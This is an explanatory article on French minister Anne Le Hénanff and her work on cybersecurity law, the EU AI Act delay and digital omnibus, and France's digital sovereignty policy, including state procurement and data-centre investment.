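# Anne Le Hénanff, French minister delegate for AI and digital affairs

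## Who is Anne Le Hénanff and what does her post cover?

Anne Le Hénanff is a French politician from Vannes, in Brittany, and a member of Horizons, the centre-right party that former prime minister Édouard Philippe founded. Since 12 October 2025 she has been France's minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs. A minister delegate is a junior minister attached to a full minister, in her case the minister for the economy and finance. Before her appointment, she had represented part of the Morbihan department in the National Assembly since 2022 and had worked mainly on cybersecurity there.

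Clara Chappaz held the AI and digital brief earlier in 2025 as minister delegate, the title the Assemblée nationale used when recording her evidence to its defence committee. On 5 October the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, gave the brief to a full minister, Naïma Moutchou, who was also to run the civil service (Présidence de la République, 2025). That government resigned the next day. When Lecornu formed another on 12 October, Moutchou moved to the overseas territories and the AI brief went back to a junior minister, Anne Le Hénanff. She was still in post in November 2026. *Souveraineté et emplois* (Molierac, 2026) reported that senators questioned her on AI strategy on 4 November, and *Cybersécurité* (2026), from the parliamentary television channel LCP, quoted her as minister on 17 November.

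### What she can decide and what others decide

As a minister delegate, Le Hénanff has no separate ministry and handles the business that her full minister, Roland Lescure, passes down to her. Full ministers sit in cabinet every week, but under the Présidence de la République's *Décret du 12 octobre 2025 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2025), she attends only when the cabinet discusses matters in her remit. The same decree added "digital" to the "industrial and energy sovereignty" already in Lescure's title, so he is formally responsible for digital sovereignty, the theme she talks about most.

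She can still launch programmes, commission studies, take bills through parliament and speak for France in EU negotiations. For instance, she decided to have the state's planning commission set up an observatory of digital dependencies. But in January 2026 she was still finalising a circular with the prime minister on new rules for how the state buys digital services.

Her remit is also wider than her title suggests. On 13 January 2026 she appeared for the first time as minister before the Assembly's economic affairs committee. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 41* (2026), she divided her work into four parts: networks and data centres, the growth of European technology companies, security and regulation, and user trust. Deputies spent a fair amount of the session on rural broadband. She told them that 94% of the French could already get a fibre connection, and that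 she wanted every household to have access to very fast broadband within a year.

Responsibility for the state's own computing lies mostly with another minister, David Amiel. He entered the government on the same day as Le Hénanff and at the same rank, as minister delegate for the civil service and state reform. By May 2026 he was a full minister, in charge of public accounts. On 20 May the two testified together, under oath, to an Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependencies. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026), Le Hénanff speaks about the private sector and leaves the Dinum (the directorate that runs digital policy across ministries) and the state purchasing directorate to Amiel. When several AI tools went out to all state employees in June 2026, Amiel explained the plan in an interview with Imperatrice (2026), *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*.

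Their responsibilities overlap. They jointly launched ministries' use of products from Mistral, the French AI company, and both signed an agreement with the French software industry in September 2026, which the government published on numerique.gouv.fr as *Pacte Numérique et IA*. A decree of 26 November 2026 may make the division less clear to outsiders, because from 1 January 2027 the Dinum becomes Ariane, the state's "reference authority" for AI and digital affairs. Ariane's most important power is over the administration itself, as the IT consultancy SFEIR points out in *Ariane succède à la DINUM et pourra imposer ses outils* (2026), although its title sounds like that of an AI regulator. It will be able to make its tools compulsory for ministries, with only temporary exemptions for which reasons must be given.

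ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency created in 2009, is a service of the prime minister under the secretary general for defence and national security (ANSSI, 2026). Le Hénanff therefore answers for the agency in parliament but does not run it. At the January hearing, a deputy attacked ANSSI for granting its cloud security qualification to a Franco-American service, and Le Hénanff defended the decision, although it had not been hers to make.

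Then there is the EU, which makes most of the law that she is asked about. Three texts come up constantly:

- The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk of the use people make of them.
- The GDPR, adopted in 2016, governs how organisations may collect and use personal data and gives people rights over that data.
- The DSA, or Digital Services Act, sets the duties of online platforms, including how they must deal with illegal content.

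All three are regulations, so they apply in France without any French law. Changing them takes a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the governments of the member states, of which France is one of 27. The Commission also enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. Le Hénanff can press it to act, and did so when she told the May inquiry that France expected the Commission to use every tool it had against platforms that break the rules, as it had done with X, which it fined €120 million.

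An EU directive sets a result and a deadline, and each member country has to write it into its own law. NIS 2 has taken up so much of Le Hénanff's time, first as a deputy and then as a minister, because it is a directive. It sets cybersecurity duties for important public and private bodies.

### Vannes, the defence committee and the cyber-defence report

Her interest in digital affairs began in local government. She worked in the private sector before becoming first deputy mayor of Vannes, responsible for digital affairs, according to her Paris Blockchain Week speaker biography. She also sat on the regional council of Brittany in 2021 and 2022 and headed a cybersecurity chair at the University of Southern Brittany. She won her Assembly seat in June 2022 and kept it in 2024. In parliament she joined the defence committee and became vice-president of a working group on the digital economy,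 security and sovereignty.

Her main work there was a report on cyber-defence, which she wrote with another deputy, Frédéric Mathieu. The defence committee set up their inquiry on 15 March 2023 as a "flash mission", though it took ten months. *Les défis de la cyberdéfense* (Le Hénanff and Mathieu, 2024) draws on 25 hearings with the armed forces, ANSSI, other ministries, journalists, NGOs and arms companies. The two deputies also visited military cyber units in Brittany and travelled to Finland and Estonia, which they thought particularly advanced. They presented the report on 17 January 2024, with 35 recommendations on governance, staff, law, equipment, future technology and parliamentary oversight.

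The governance part is the most relevant to her later job. In the Assemblée nationale committee's *Compte rendu n° 34* (2024), Le Hénanff argues that the state's cyber-defence policy was hard to follow and had to cover the whole country, well beyond the ministries. She wanted hospitals, local authorities and operators of vital services to be able to draw on the armed forces' expertise in a major cyber crisis, which would require closer ties between the armed forces and ANSSI. She argued for this partly because ANSSI had limited staff, above all in its monitoring and alert centre, and already relied on private firms to respond to some incidents. NIS 2 was about to add to its work. She and Mathieu wanted the centre to have more staff.

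The report calls recruitment at the defence procurement agency "particularly alarming". The armed forces had a target of 953 full-time cyber posts by 2030. The chapter on equipment has a passage headed "the Microsoft trap", followed by one on whether free software would be a sensible alternative, so the concern about American suppliers that runs through her time as minister began well before she took office. The legal chapter cites the Pegasus and Predator spyware affairs as evidence that the market in offensive cyber-weapons needs regulating. As a deputy's report, it was not binding. The military spending law for 2024 to 2030 had already set aside €4 billion for cyber-defence, up from €1.6 billion in the previous law.

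Le Hénanff continued to pursue the subject with a written question to the armed forces minister, *Actualisation de la revue stratégique de cyberdéfense*, about updating the government's 2018 strategic review of cyber-defence.

### The SREN law

While the report was under way, parliament was working on a bill to secure and regulate the digital space, which became the SREN law of 21 May 2024. Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister, took it through parliament. According to her biography, Le Hénanff worked on cloud services and the link with the EU's Data Act, whose aims include making it easier for customers to change cloud provider. Other parts of the law deal with online scams and children's access to pornographic sites.

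As minister, she inherited the job of putting the law into effect. A French law of this kind often does little until the government issues decrees that fill in the details, and in May 2026 she said 84% of them had been issued. One is an order on her old subject, issued under Article 27, which sets to zero the fee a cloud company may charge for moving a customer's data to a competitor. Another, under Article 31, covers the protection of the state's sensitive data.

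The law provides for an anti-scam filter to protect users from fraudulent websites, but the measure has been delayed. In January 2026 the deputy Louise Morel complained that the decree had still not appeared twenty months after the law, and put the cost of online fraud at €5.3 billion a year. Le Hénanff replied that the text was in preparation. The government had chosen a body to run the filter, the police office against cybercrime, only in mid-December, and it had yet to decide who would supply the staff. Le Hénanff was due to meet the deputies who had worked on the law the day after her reply, but she gave no date for the decree.

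### The resilience bill and NIS 2

The bill that transposes NIS 2, known as the resilience bill, also covers two other EU texts, one on the physical and organisational resilience of critical bodies and one on the financial sector. The Senate passed it in the spring of 2025. In the Assembly, a special committee split the work among rapporteurs, the deputies who study a text and lead the committee's discussion of it. Éric Bothorel was general rapporteur, and Catherine Hervieu took the first part. Le Hénanff took the second part, on cybersecurity, which transposes NIS 2, according to the Assemblée nationale.

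She knew the bill about as well as anyone in parliament. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 16* (2025) records her at the committee's opening discussion on 9 September 2025, and Bothorel, Bouloux and colleagues filed the committee's report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale* (2025), the following day. One of the amendments she defended was a technical one to clarify Article 13, which exempts bodies that already face equivalent requirements under another EU law. Bothorel tabled an identical amendment, according to the Assemblée nationale. A month later she was in the government, and the bill was waiting for a debate in the full chamber.

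The bill waited more than a year. At the January 2026 hearing, Le Hénanff presented it as one of the government's two main tools for cybersecurity, along with a national strategy then in preparation, and said it would raise the level of protection in 15,000 public and private bodies. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement National, asked when the bill would come up. He pointed out that hackers had just got into the systems of the employment agency and two ministries, that transposition was already two years late, and that Lescure had been unable to give a timetable the week before. Le Hénanff answered that the government would meet its obligation to transpose, but that she could not give a precise date.

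"Two years" was an exaggeration at that point, because the EU's deadline was 17 October 2024 and France was fifteen months late. But the complaint was fair in substance, and "two years" was accurate by the time the Assembly voted.

The delay was caused mainly by a single article on encrypted messaging, and had little to do with the 15,000 bodies. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal scramble messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, and French investigators have long wanted access. During the debate on a law against drug trafficking, the Assembly had rejected an attempt to require such "backdoors". Senators wanted to settle the matter, so they added Article 16 bis to the resilience bill, against the government's advice. According to *Loi Résilience* (Baba Aissa, 2026), the article would have forbidden the state to impose backdoors on encrypted messaging. In the autumn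 of 2025, the Assembly's special committee approved the article and widened it. This was the committee's position, not necessarily Le Hénanff's.

The bill then disappeared from view. Several unnamed members of parliament blamed the intelligence services, particularly the domestic service, for blocking it, according to LCP's *Loi sur la cybersécurité* (2026). Their claim is anonymous, but it fits what followed. Boero (2026) reported in *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France !* that a debate planned for 7 October 2026 fell through, officially because of a crowded agenda, but with the dispute over encryption as the underlying reason. Time for the bill finally opened up because deputies were about to reject the revenue half of the 2027 budget, which freed days in the chamber, according to LCP's *Comment le rejet du budget 2027 pourrait débloquer l'examen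 d'une loi* (2026).

Le Hénanff made the deal that let the bill through. She promised that the government would not bring back any measure to weaken encrypted messaging before the end of the parliamentary session. In return, the government wanted Article 16 bis removed. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, repeated the promise in the chamber on 10 November, and deputies deleted the article by 69 votes to 37. According to LCP, supporters of the deletion argued that the article was too broadly worded and would have outlawed intelligence techniques that the law already allows.

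The exchange is uneven because an article of law would have lasted until parliament repealed it, whereas the promise expires with the session, and France elects a new president in 2027. Loupia (2026), in *Loi "résilience"*, therefore described the government as giving up on backdoors only for now. But the bill had been stuck for a year while the attacks continued, and without some such bargain it might well have stayed stuck.

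The Assembly passed the bill on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64. The number of bodies with reinforced cybersecurity duties would rise from about 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000, across 18 sectors, and those that failed to meet these duties would face penalties. ANSSI would gain stronger inspection powers. According to *Projet de loi NIS 2* (Loupia, 2026), the agency could also require a hospital or an electricity supplier to tell its users about an attack, or could announce the attack itself. Le Hénanff called the bill "a real change of paradigm" for companies. It would also bring ANSSI the extra work she had warned about in 2024. She told deputies in January that the agency needed more resources, but that decision is not hers because ANSSI answers to the prime minister.

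The vote was only a first reading. Deputies and senators now have to agree on a common version. Encryption is an obvious issue on which they could disagree, because the Senate wrote Article 16 bis and the Assembly removed it. France was more than two years behind the European timetable on 28 November, according to Olivier (2026) in *Cyberattaques à répétition*. The delay has also led to a case against France before the EU's Court of Justice.

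## What is her position on the AI Act delay and the digital omnibus?

Le Hénanff asked the EU to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by a year, at a time when France was missing the EU's deadline on NIS 2. The duties for tools such as CV sorters will start sixteen months late. She has said much less about the companion proposal to loosen data protection rules, which is still under negotiation.

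The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages, and most high-risk systems had until 2 August 2026 to comply. Software that analyses CVs, marks exams or assesses loan applications counts as high-risk because an error or bias can deprive someone of a job, a diploma or a home.

The French think tank Renaissance Numérique, in *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026), lists what the Act requires. A company that sells a CV-sorting tool must manage the tool's risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and keep logs. It must also inform the employers who buy the tool, make sure a person can oversee it, and show it is robust. Then it must assess whether the tool conforms to the Act, sign a declaration saying so, put a CE mark on it and register it with the EU.

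The Act states these duties in general terms. For example, it requires a system to be robust but doesn't say which test would prove that it is. Harmonised European standards are supposed to supply that detail, and a company that follows them can presume it complies. But the standards were late. Companies could still have complied in August 2026, but they would have had to guess what a regulator would accept. The French Senate's European affairs committee criticised almost everything else about the reform, but accepted in *Omnibus numérique européen* (2026) that the late standards had made a postponement necessary.

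### The statement in Berlin

Le Hénanff asked for a delay to the AI Act on 18 November 2025, at a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, the day before the Commission was due to publish its digital omnibus proposal. She backed a 12-month freeze on the high-risk duties to give companies time to adapt, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. She said the Act came with "too many uncertainties", which were slowing Europe's ability to innovate while the United States and China led the race. Armangau and Genovese (2025), in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*, quote her as adding, "We simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate."

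*12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that she presented the one-year delay as the position of both the French and German governments. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, confirmed that Germany wanted a delay but went further than she did. He said the rules needed continual reworking because the world was moving so fast, and he preferred a "learn-by-mistakes" approach in which companies first build products and then examine closely how they work. The AI Act requires much of that checking before a product goes on sale, so he was objecting to the law's design as well as its timing.

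Le Hénanff's case for delay combined concern about uncertainty with the complaint that Europe regulates while its rivals race ahead. A delay resolves the uncertainty if the standards arrive in the meantime, but the complaint about rivals could still be made in 2027, when the duties are again due to start. She has not said that she wants the duties abolished.

Her support mattered because the member states were divided. Germany had already called for the EU to "stop the clock", and Sweden and Czechia had argued for a delay for months. Spain and the Netherlands thought a delay would weaken the Act's safeguards before they took effect, according to CADE. Before she backed a delay, a leaked draft of the Commission's proposal had put the start of the high-risk duties in December 2027, later than the date she was asking for.

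### From proposal to law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published two proposals, the AI omnibus and the data omnibus. In the AI omnibus, it proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other tools to help companies comply, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). Companies would not face a duty before they had the means to meet it, but they also could not know the start date in advance.

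France Digitale, the lobby for French start-ups, opposed this floating date in March 2026, although it thought the AI omnibus was good for start-ups overall. It asked for fixed dates and wanted the Commission to publish its guidelines ideally at least six months before each one. The senators, who agreed with the lobby on little else on this subject, also thought fixed dates were necessary for legal certainty. Le Hénanff had herself complained of uncertainty, and a floating date would have left the start date unknown.

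Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states) and the Commission reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that set fixed dates. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The Council gave its final approval before the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the date of entry into force as 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

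For the company with the CV-sorting tool, the deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Le Hénanff had asked for a 12-month delay, to 2 August 2027, so the company got four months more than she requested. Until the new deadline, it can keep selling the tool without the documentation, logs and human oversight that the Act will require. A job applicant whom the tool rejects this winter still has other protections, including the GDPR, which restricts decisions made by automated means alone. The outcome of the data omnibus therefore matters to the applicant too.

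AI that serves as a safety component in a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, has until 2 August 2028 to comply. The original deadline was 2 August 2027, so the delay is the one year that Le Hénanff asked for. Machinery will follow its own safety rules rather than the Act's full high-risk regime, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to those rules, according to Renaissance Numérique.

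Fixed dates also have a weakness, because the standards could be late again. Companies would then be in the same position as in 2026, and the EU would have to either enforce the duties without standards or postpone them a second time.

The new regulation also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so an AI feature that only assists the user or improves performance is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its failure could endanger health or safety. It extends some of the relief for small companies to slightly larger ones and bans "nudification" apps, a ban France had pushed for in the Council. Companies may also process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in an AI system, but only when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. France Digitale had lobbied against tight limits on this exception, arguing that start-ups need flexibility to check their systems for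 bias.

On 20 May 2026, between the political deal and the Parliament's vote, Le Hénanff told the Assembly inquiry into digital dependencies that she was delighted with the outcome. She said French and European companies had been waiting for the delay. She linked it to the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, and took the report as an invitation to simplify whatever was superfluous.

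### The data omnibus

The data omnibus would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and the way organisations report cyber incidents. The hardest argument has been over what counts as personal data. The GDPR covers pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name but someone with the right information can still identify them. If a recruiter replaces the names in a file of CVs with codes, an applicant's schools and employers may still be enough to identify them.

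White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under the Commission's proposal, such data would not necessarily have counted as personal, even if someone could use them to identify an individual. The GDPR does not cover non-personal data, so AI companies could have trained their systems on them without asking anyone's consent.

At the January 2026 hearing of the economic affairs committee, Cyrielle Chatelain, an Ecologist deputy, said that Europe could be proud of the GDPR and that the omnibus might undermine it, and asked for Le Hénanff's position. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, Le Hénanff answered in one sentence that the omnibus was meant to simplify the rules on AI and data protection so that French companies could compete better with the American giants.

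Le Hénanff explained the purpose of the proposal but did not say whether it would weaken the GDPR, which was what Chatelain wanted to know. Earlier in the same reply, she had argued that American money in French data centres did not threaten sovereignty, because the technology inside them was French and subject to the GDPR. Any loosening of the GDPR would weaken that reassurance.

By 20 May her tone was more cautious than in January. She told the inquiry that France was approaching the data omnibus with particular attention to the balance between simplification and data protection, according to the Assemblée nationale. She did not commit France to a position on any particular article.

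The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, which the Irish presidency announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which they had been defending since February with the support of the EU's data protection authorities. They still want to make AI training easier, by letting companies train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymising it, where they have a "legitimate interest". People would have a right to object, which is a weaker protection than consent because a person has to know about the training and act to stop it.

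France's preferences are clearest on cookies. The Commission had proposed letting users make one choice about tracking, for instance in their browser, which websites would have to respect, sparing people repeated banners for at least six months. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that France and Germany were among the countries that opposed the plan, warning of harm to the European economy, and that the Council dropped it. It was the only part of the package that civil society groups had welcomed and the simplification that ordinary users were most likely to notice, but France put the possible cost to business first.

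Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, but France did not. Rudl reports that the European Parliament should have its own position in February 2027, and that the final negotiations can begin only after that.

### The objections and the replies

Before the Commission published the package, three large NGOs told Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, in a letter that the changes went "far beyond mere simplification" and would deregulate core parts of the GDPR and the AI Act. A year later, a wider coalition of NGOs, trade unions, consumer groups, academics and companies made the same objection to the data omnibus. *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French human rights league (LDH), adds that reopening settled legal concepts would make the law more complicated and less certain. If the coalition is right,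 the reform fails both its own standard and the one Le Hénanff applied in Berlin.

French patients' associations have made a similar complaint about health data. France Assos Santé's *Omnibus numérique* (2026) warns that the proposal could weaken some GDPR protections and create new uncertainty for patients.

The Senate committee's report, published in May 2026, was more awkward for the government because it was a cross-party report from parliament. Its rapporteurs were the centrist Catherine Morin-Desailly and the Socialist Karine Daniel. They thought the need for a delay showed that the Commission had failed to plan ahead, and they objected to changing the rules in a hurry under pressure from the big platforms. They welcomed some of the simplification, such as giving organisations 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach. But they opposed special treatment for AI in the use of sensitive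 data without sufficient safeguards, and they called on the government to watch "scrupulously" over the protection of personal data.

The Council's October position gives the senators much of what they wanted. It leaves the definition of personal data unchanged, keeps the cookie rules in the ePrivacy directive, where the senators thought they belonged, and replaces a single European portal for reporting cyber incidents with national ones. The senators had feared that one portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, would become a single point of failure. The use of sensitive data is still likely to cause disagreement, since the Council would allow it in AI training with new safeguards and the Sénat report asks for more than the promise of safeguards.

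The think tank Renaissance Numérique accepts that the law needed simplifying and that some of the AI omnibus was useful. It objects mainly to the process, in which the EU passed an AI Act it could not enforce on time, then amended it quickly, with less time for consultation and parliamentary scrutiny. It wants the Commission, when drafting future laws, to make sure that standards and guidelines will be ready, and it would prefer the EU to enforce existing rules before reopening them. Like the senators, it opposes any change to the definition of personal data.

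Le Hénanff says that simpler rules help French companies compete with American ones. Some members of the European Parliament told Armangau and Genovese that they feared the package would mostly benefit American Big Tech instead. The senators also pointed out that American and Chinese companies supply the great majority of the platforms and AI systems that dominate the European market. These companies would benefit from a delay too, and from a looser rule on training data, which is worth most to the companies that hold the most data.

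The best evidence for Le Hénanff's position comes from the parts of the AI omnibus aimed at smaller firms. France Digitale welcomed lighter documentation, simpler procedures and better access to "sandboxes", where a company can test a system under a regulator's supervision. These measures do favour Europeans, because most European AI companies are small by American standards. But France Digitale's support for the AI omnibus does not settle the argument about the GDPR. On that, the government still appeals to the "balance" that Le Hénanff mentioned in May, and the Council's text comes closest to defining it.

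### New Delhi, the G7 and the most capable models

Le Hénanff's worry about Europe regulating alone also shaped her goals for international meetings. In January 2026 she told deputies that digital regulation could be fully effective only internationally, and that otherwise there would always be ways around it. She wanted the AI summit in New Delhi the following month and France's G7 presidency to produce concrete results for responsible technology that serves people.

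President Macron set out France's position in New Delhi, as quoted in the Deccan Chronicle's *Macron Tells AI Summit He's Determined to Shape Rules With Allies* (2026): "We are determined to continue to shape the rules of the game." MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) reported that 89 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the EU, endorsed the summit's final declaration. The signatories agreed on a shared vision of trusted and efficient AI, which is far from the international regulation Le Hénanff had described in January.

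She was more directly involved in the G7's digital meeting, which she hosted at the finance ministry in Paris on 29 May. A few days later Isabelle Rauch, a deputy from her own party, asked her in the Assembly what would come of it. Rauch named AI safety first among the subjects France had put on the agenda. In the Assemblée nationale's *G7 numérique*, Le Hénanff lists three results: a common view of open-source AI, self-assessment tools for measuring organisations' readiness for AI, and common principles for protecting children online, a subject she said the G7 had not taken up before. She made clear that the list was incomplete, but it included neither safety nor the environmental sustainability of AI, a topic she had proposed to her G7 counterparts.

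Rauch had also praised the AI Act as a world reference and argued that strict rules could make companies more competitive. Le Hénanff did not address this and talked instead about spreading AI through the economy and building data centres in France.

She has said little about dangers from the most capable models themselves. In January she spoke of risks to democracy, values and vulnerable people, especially children, and called for stronger powers to investigate and punish abuses of generative AI. These are mostly harms that people cause with the technology. The AI Office in Brussels is largely responsible for supervising the companies behind general-purpose models, and the AI omnibus gave it wider powers, including on-site inspections of the AI systems it oversees.

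French deputies have raised the most capable models largely as a matter of access. In the Assemblée nationale's *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, Patricia Lemoine asks what guarantees France has when the American company Anthropic reserves Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, for about forty organisations, nearly all American. Another deputy told the government that AI tools used across Europe had stopped working overnight after Washington made a decision citing cybersecurity. The deputy called AI a weapon rather than a market, and recalled Le Hénanff's ambition to make France one of the sovereign powers in the field.

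## What does she mean by AI sovereignty, and what has been done?

Le Hénanff gave a full definition of digital sovereignty on 20 May 2026, to the Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependencies. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, she said it requires France to know what it depends on, to develop French and European products to replace some of what it imports, and to defend its values by enforcing rules that protect children, workers and consumers and let companies compete on equal terms. She counts AI among the strategic sectors, along with cloud services, quantum computing and cybersecurity.

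She also told the deputies that in some sectors, such as software and microprocessors, France would never be sovereign, or would become so only after a very long and costly effort. AI is software that runs on microprocessors, so this applies to much of her own brief. Her aim is closer to a dependence that France has chosen and can manage. In January she had told the economic affairs committee that mastering a technology means "choosing, qualifying, securing and steering" it, not producing all of it alone.

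Her three requirements describe a programme of work, so a buyer can't use them to judge whether a particular product is sovereign. Amiel, testifying beside her, was more useful on that point. He defined sovereignty as the capacity to make one's own laws and listed three dangers: foreign laws that apply to French data, a supplier that suddenly cuts off service, and a supplier that sharply raises prices because the customer cannot leave. He added that a company may be reassuring on one of these and less so on another.

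### Measuring dependence and deciding who is European

Le Hénanff thought earlier French policies had lacked coherence, and she wanted to start by measuring the problem. The planning commission's observatory is meant to establish where each industry in France depends on others, how heavily, and at what risk. In May it was still collecting answers to an online questionnaire, due by 12 June. When Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked for a timetable for leaving Microsoft and other non-European suppliers, Le Hénanff could only point to the questionnaire.

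Her other early project was to define a "European digital service". France and Germany agreed to do this at the Berlin summit of November 2025, where she also called for a delay to the AI Act. She wants governments to give European suppliers preference in public purchasing, which they cannot do until they agree which suppliers are European. France proposed considering the location of a company's head office, the number of staff or contractors it has in Europe, and the European share of the value it creates.

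An exchange at the May hearing shows why a European head office is not enough to make a company European. Amiel had said that 54% of the software bought in 2025 through Ugap, a central purchasing body for the state and local authorities, came from French or European publishers. Chatelain objected that Asterès, the firm behind the figure, had counted VMware, an American software company, as European because its head office was in Ireland. The tests for staff and value added might well exclude VMware, but they would not exclude an American-owned company that does its work in Europe.

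Chatelain therefore asked whether a product could be sovereign if the capital behind it was not European. Le Hénanff replied, without mentioning capital, that European preference came less naturally to Germany than to France and that the talks were going well.

One possible reason is that French technology companies need foreign money. Le Hénanff told the inquiry that they can usually finance their launch in France, but that there are too few investors, even across the EU, once they need €100 million to €300 million. She had recently visited Sekoia, a French cybersecurity company whose head feared he could not raise more than €100 million in Europe. American investors were interested, and she asked whether he should turn down €200 million from them or take it and try to become a world leader. If the definition took capital into account, Sekoia might lose its European status by accepting the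 money. If it did not, a preference meant to build up European suppliers could enrich American owners.

Chatelain also asked whether start-ups sold to foreign buyers should repay their public aid. The inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, had to repeat the question before Le Hénanff answered it. She ruled out reclaiming the research tax credit and said she relied on the Treasury's screening of foreign investments, which can block a deal or attach conditions. To raise more European money, she suggested extending the French "Tibi" scheme, which has raised about €15 billion for technology funds, to the rest of the EU. She left most new ideas to the 2027 presidential campaign.

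She hoped to present the Franco-German definition at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, in June. It is unclear whether the two governments delivered it. She wanted to use it in the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act, if enough other countries agreed. In November she was still telling the Senate that she favored European preference.

### What the state buys

The government has gone furthest with its own purchases, many of which are Amiel's responsibility. Under the prime minister's circular of 5 February 2026, prepared with the economy and digital ministries, a ministry that needs software should share a tool the state already has if it can, otherwise buy a sovereign one, and build its own only as a last resort. Buyers must apply sovereignty and security criteria. According to Amiel, software purchases above €2 million now require the Dinum's approval.

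The circular covers a fairly small market. Amiel put the state's digital spending in 2025 at €4.2 billion, excluding its agencies. Le Hénanff compared a similar figure with the roughly €47 billion that companies in the CAC 40, France's main stock market index, spend on digital products and services. She has no equivalent instruction for those companies, only meetings that match suppliers with buyers and "Je choisis la French Tech", a campaign dating from 2023 to bring large companies and start-ups together. Members of the Cigref, which represents large companies on digital matters, had told the inquiry that replacing a tool only to reduce dependence had little appeal. Chatelain asked twice how the government could redirect private spending, and Le Hénanff proposed nothing new.

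The rules on sensitive data took longer. The decree implementing Article 31 of the SREN law came out on 16 April 2026, almost two years after the law itself. Amiel told the inquiry that sovereign services had accounted for 62% of public cloud purchases in 2025, which is a good figure for the government but predates the decree. On 23 April the national health data platform chose the French company Scaleway to replace Microsoft's Azure, with the move due between the end of 2026 and early 2027. The decree is supposed to bring about this sort of change, but the choice came only a week after it, too soon to credit the decree alone.

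Amiel also told the inquiry how ministries use Mistral's products. An assistant based on Mistral's models runs on Outscale servers with SecNumCloud, ANSSI's security qualification for cloud services. In May, 10,000 state employees were testing it, and he planned to extend it to the rest during the year. He worried that staff were already secretly using free consumer tools because they worked well, and thought the state would lose them as users unless its own assistant was as good.

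The pact that both ministers signed with the software industry on 10 September is a framework for discussion, which the Dinum will run for a renewable three-year term. Its first working groups cover office software, the use of AI to test systems for weaknesses, and software to secure critical infrastructure, according to numerique.gouv.fr. Companies can join if they have their head office and industrial capacity in France and are not subject to foreign rules with extraterritorial reach. Joining gives them no privileged access to state contracts, although Le Hénanff had told the inquiry that French start-ups needed orders above all.

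### S3NS and the limits of SecNumCloud

S3NS, which is owned by the French defence group Thales, sells cloud services that use Google's technology. ANSSI has granted it the SecNumCloud qualification. Critics say this lets Google operate under a French name in a market the qualification was supposed to protect. Le Hénanff defended ANSSI's decision in January. Her general argument for SecNumCloud, which she gave to the inquiry in May, is that it helps protect France from extraterritorial laws. S3NS also fits her idea of mastering a technology without producing all of it.

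Using a qualified French operator addresses one of the three dangers Amiel lists, foreign laws that reach French data. It protects less against the other two, because customers would still rely on Google's technology if Google stopped supplying updates or raised its price. Le Hénanff's legal argument does not deal with that reliance. But her critics have not said how much American technology they would allow in qualified services. A consistent ban could also exclude French cloud companies that use American chips.

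### The €109 billion of data centres

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment, nearly all of it private. In January 2026 Le Hénanff described the whole sum as money for data centres, according to the Assemblée nationale. But in May she put the data centre share at €90 billion. She also said, citing a United Nations report, that investors had by then committed €69 billion of the total, including €25 billion for data centres. Both times she said three quarters of the twelve main projects had secured a site.

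The investors include Amazon, the American property company Prologis, and French and other European companies. MGX, an Emirati fund, accounts for about €50 billion. It belongs to the consortium for a campus of eleven data centres at Fouju, south-east of Paris, with Mistral, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the American chipmaker Nvidia. Fouju is one of five sites that will get a grid connection in three or four years instead of the usual ten.

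Chatelain feared that foreign companies would take large amounts of French electricity and keep the computing power for themselves. She saw no rule that would reserve part of that computing power for French or European users. She cited Amazon's cloud business, AWS, saying that even if its machines were in France, the computing power served Americans and the profit went back to the United States.

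Le Hénanff replied that deputies should distinguish investors from operators, because investing in a data centre does not give access to its machines or the data on them. For sensitive data she relies on SecNumCloud. The distinction is a reasonable answer on MGX if MGX only provides money, but it does not address the point about AWS, which runs its own machines. Le Hénanff also did not say who would operate each of the announced sites or how much capacity French companies would get. In January she argued that American money was harmless because the technology inside the buildings was French, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's role at Fouju and with what she said in May about microprocessors.

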